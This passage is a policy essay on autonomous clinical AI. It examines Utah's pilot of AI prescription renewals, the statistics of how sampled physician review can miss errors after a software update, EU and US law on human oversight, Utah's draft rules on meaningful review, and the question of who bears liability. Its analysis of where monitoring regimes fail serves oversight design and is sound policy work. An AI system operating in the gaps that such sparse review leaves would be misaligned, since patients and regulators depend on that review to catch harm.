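Doctors know what most of these drugs do, and guidelines cover when to continue them. Less is known about the third drug in septic shock, so even if the computer agreed with its doctors 1,250 times, that would show only that it makes similar choices, not that those choices are right.

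### Taking authority back

Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, but it can use this power well only if somebody notices that the system has got worse.

In phase three, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month, and a software update raises its rate of serious errors to 2%. About 20 patients a month would then receive a prescription they should not have. A 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has a 36% chance of including none of the errors. For a 10% sample, the chance is 13%. Reviewers who saw a single error might also attribute it to chance.

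The state could improve its chances by temporarily reviewing every renewal after each update, and by sampling more heavily from the riskier drugs. It could also set a stopping rule in advance, such as returning to full review after two serious errors in a month. Without one, officials would have to decide under pressure from a company that wants to keep its customers and from patients who like the service.

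Withdrawing an AI's authority should take less evidence than granting it, as long as the fallback is safe. Wrongly suspending renewals wastes some of patients' time and money, while wrongly continuing them could kill someone. But if clinics have stopped handling renewals because the AI does them, a suspension could leave thousands of patients without medicine. A hospital whose doctors no longer adjust norepinephrine by hand would have the same difficulty if it had to switch off its pumps. Moving a task down from A3 to A2 is less disruptive than stopping it, but it still requires enough people with the time and skill to review every case.

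For a third drug, a stopping rule based on wrong choices would not work, because nobody would know which choices were wrong. The hospital could still withdraw permission when a condition for it fails because data are missing, the patient is unlike those in the trial, or new guidelines change the treatment patients receive beforehand.

### What the law requires

European law already restricts full autonomy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that other laws authorise. If the exception is based on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for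 health data.

Token approval by a human doesn't exempt a decision from the article. European data protection authorities say that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose doctors approved whatever the computer recommended might be making automated decisions, even if a doctor signed each one.

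Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates how companies design high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The article also mentions automation bias. It does not generally require a person to approve each case, so a pump at A3 could comply if a doctor could monitor and stop it.

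The article was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as helping judges apply the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves and do not have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA eased its guidance on how it interprets this exemption. The exemption does not cover an AI that acts alone, because no clinician reviews its recommendations. The FDA authorised autonomous eye-screening software as a device after a trial.

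By that logic, the agency could require the same of an AI that renews prescriptions, which Aaron thinks meets the definition of a device. But the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah also relaxed its own rules, so much of the oversight that would normally come from a regulator comes from the contract instead.

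Utah may soon replace such improvised arrangements with a statute. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state's AI office published on 24 November 2026. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. This definition excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran, and letting an output go ahead unless someone objects. It also excludes review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

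Under this definition, only the review in phase one of the Doctronic pilot could qualify as meaningful. From phase two on, the system would legally count as autonomous and could operate only under a special agreement with the state. The exclusion of overloaded reviewers is the most valuable part of the definition and the hardest to enforce.

### Blame without control

A supervisor who has little control over a system may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash because, she argued, they protect the technology and the company behind it from blame. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the situation.

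Experiments with mock juries suggest that AI changes how people assign blame. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a patient's brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. But if participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the figure fell to 48.8%.

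These people judged a doctor who ignored good advice, not one who followed bad advice. Still, a doctor who knew of the result would have a reason to follow the computer even when she disagreed, which would make her a worse check on it. Telling juries how often a system is wrong would weaken that incentive. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect a doctor in court, though there is little evidence that it makes her more accurate.

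Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to measure how much a person actually contributes, in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020). Their measure, called ResQu, uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is. In a simple case, let *A* be the action that is finally taken and *S* the system's output. The person's share of causal responsibility is

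*R* = H(*A* | *S*) / H(*A*),

the uncertainty about the action that remains once the system's output is known, divided by the uncertainty there was without it. If the output lets an observer predict the action perfectly, the person has added nothing and *R* is 0. If the output reveals nothing about the action, *R* is 1.

Suppose the computer recommends epinephrine for half the patients, and the doctor is equally likely to follow either recommendation.

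| How often the doctor follows the computer | Her share of causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer found that a person's share of the responsibility is often small even when their role is important. They conclude that a general policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading. A hospital can use this measure of responsibility as a check. If a doctor has approved 99% of recommendations, it is hard to maintain that she is the one deciding.

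But ResQu measures a supervisor's influence, not her judgement. A doctor who tossed a coin for each patient would follow the computer half the time and score 1. A doctor who examined every patient carefully and always reached the computer's conclusion would score 0, as would one who accepted every recommendation without examining anyone. Because the score is an average, a doctor who intervened only once a year, to stop a tenfold overdose, would also score close to 0, though she might save a life. ResQu can therefore show that a supervisor has little effect on outcomes, but a court would need other evidence to decide whether she did her job.

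### Who should answer for the result

Parsons and Rodman (2026) argue for physician accountability. One reason for it is that a patient can find a physician and question her. When a doctor renews the wrong drug, responsibility runs through a named clinician, a licence, a board and an insurer, according to an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. When the renewal is automated, it runs through the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Any of these five can blame the others. A doctor who has to answer for the result also has a strong reason to check it.

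That reason helps only if the doctor can check the recommendation. Holding her accountable for a recommendation she has no time to examine, or no means of judging, will not make it safer. It may give the hospital a reason to hire a cheaper supervisor to sign off on recommendations. Billings argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible, and the same principle suggests that a doctor who is not in command should not carry the responsibility alone.

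The alternative is to place responsibility with whoever controls the system. A developer can correct a fault for every patient at once, and knows which version is running and how it was tested. A hospital decides where to use the system, how many cases each doctor reviews and when to switch it off. Both can insure themselves and spread the cost over many patients. Assigning responsibility then no longer requires a person to approve each case, which removes one of the main arguments against autonomy.

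Under Utah's draft law, anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews the case would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. This would include the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, possibly a hospital. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves. A clinician who relied on a wrong output would have some protection if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error.

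Responsibility is less clear in the present pilot. The contract preserves patients' legal remedies against Doctronic, which says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI. But the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The state has also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal was as the named prescriber. That is fair to a person who decided nothing, but it means the person named on the prescription is not accountable for it. American courts have not settled who is liable in such cases, as the law professor Michelle Mello explains in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

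If liability moves to the developer, the company may make its system pass on so many cases that it helps nobody, or avoid the sickest patients. A hospital may also need information that only the developer has. According to Nonalgorithmic, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools work and perform from 28 December 2026, but Utah's draft would have hospitals obtain that information before they use a tool.

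A deeper problem with relying on lawsuits in poorly understood domains is that it is hard to prove a mistake caused the harm. Suppose a computer chooses the wrong third drug for septic shock, raising the risk of death from 40% to 50%. Of every 50 patients who die after receiving it, 40 would have died anyway, assuming it saved nobody who would have died on the right drug. The chance that the choice killed any particular one of those 50 is therefore 20%. Courts usually ask whether a mistake more likely than not caused the harm, so the family would normally lose, although some American states allow a claim for a lost chance of survival. In practice the family's case would be even weaker, because nobody could prove that the drug was the wrong one.

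It would make no difference whether the defendant was the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Regulators can instead impose duties that do not depend on proving what killed a particular patient. They could require whoever controls the system to keep complete logs, report changes in its recommendations, pay for trials that compare the drugs, and stop using it for a task when the conditions for permitting that use no longer hold.
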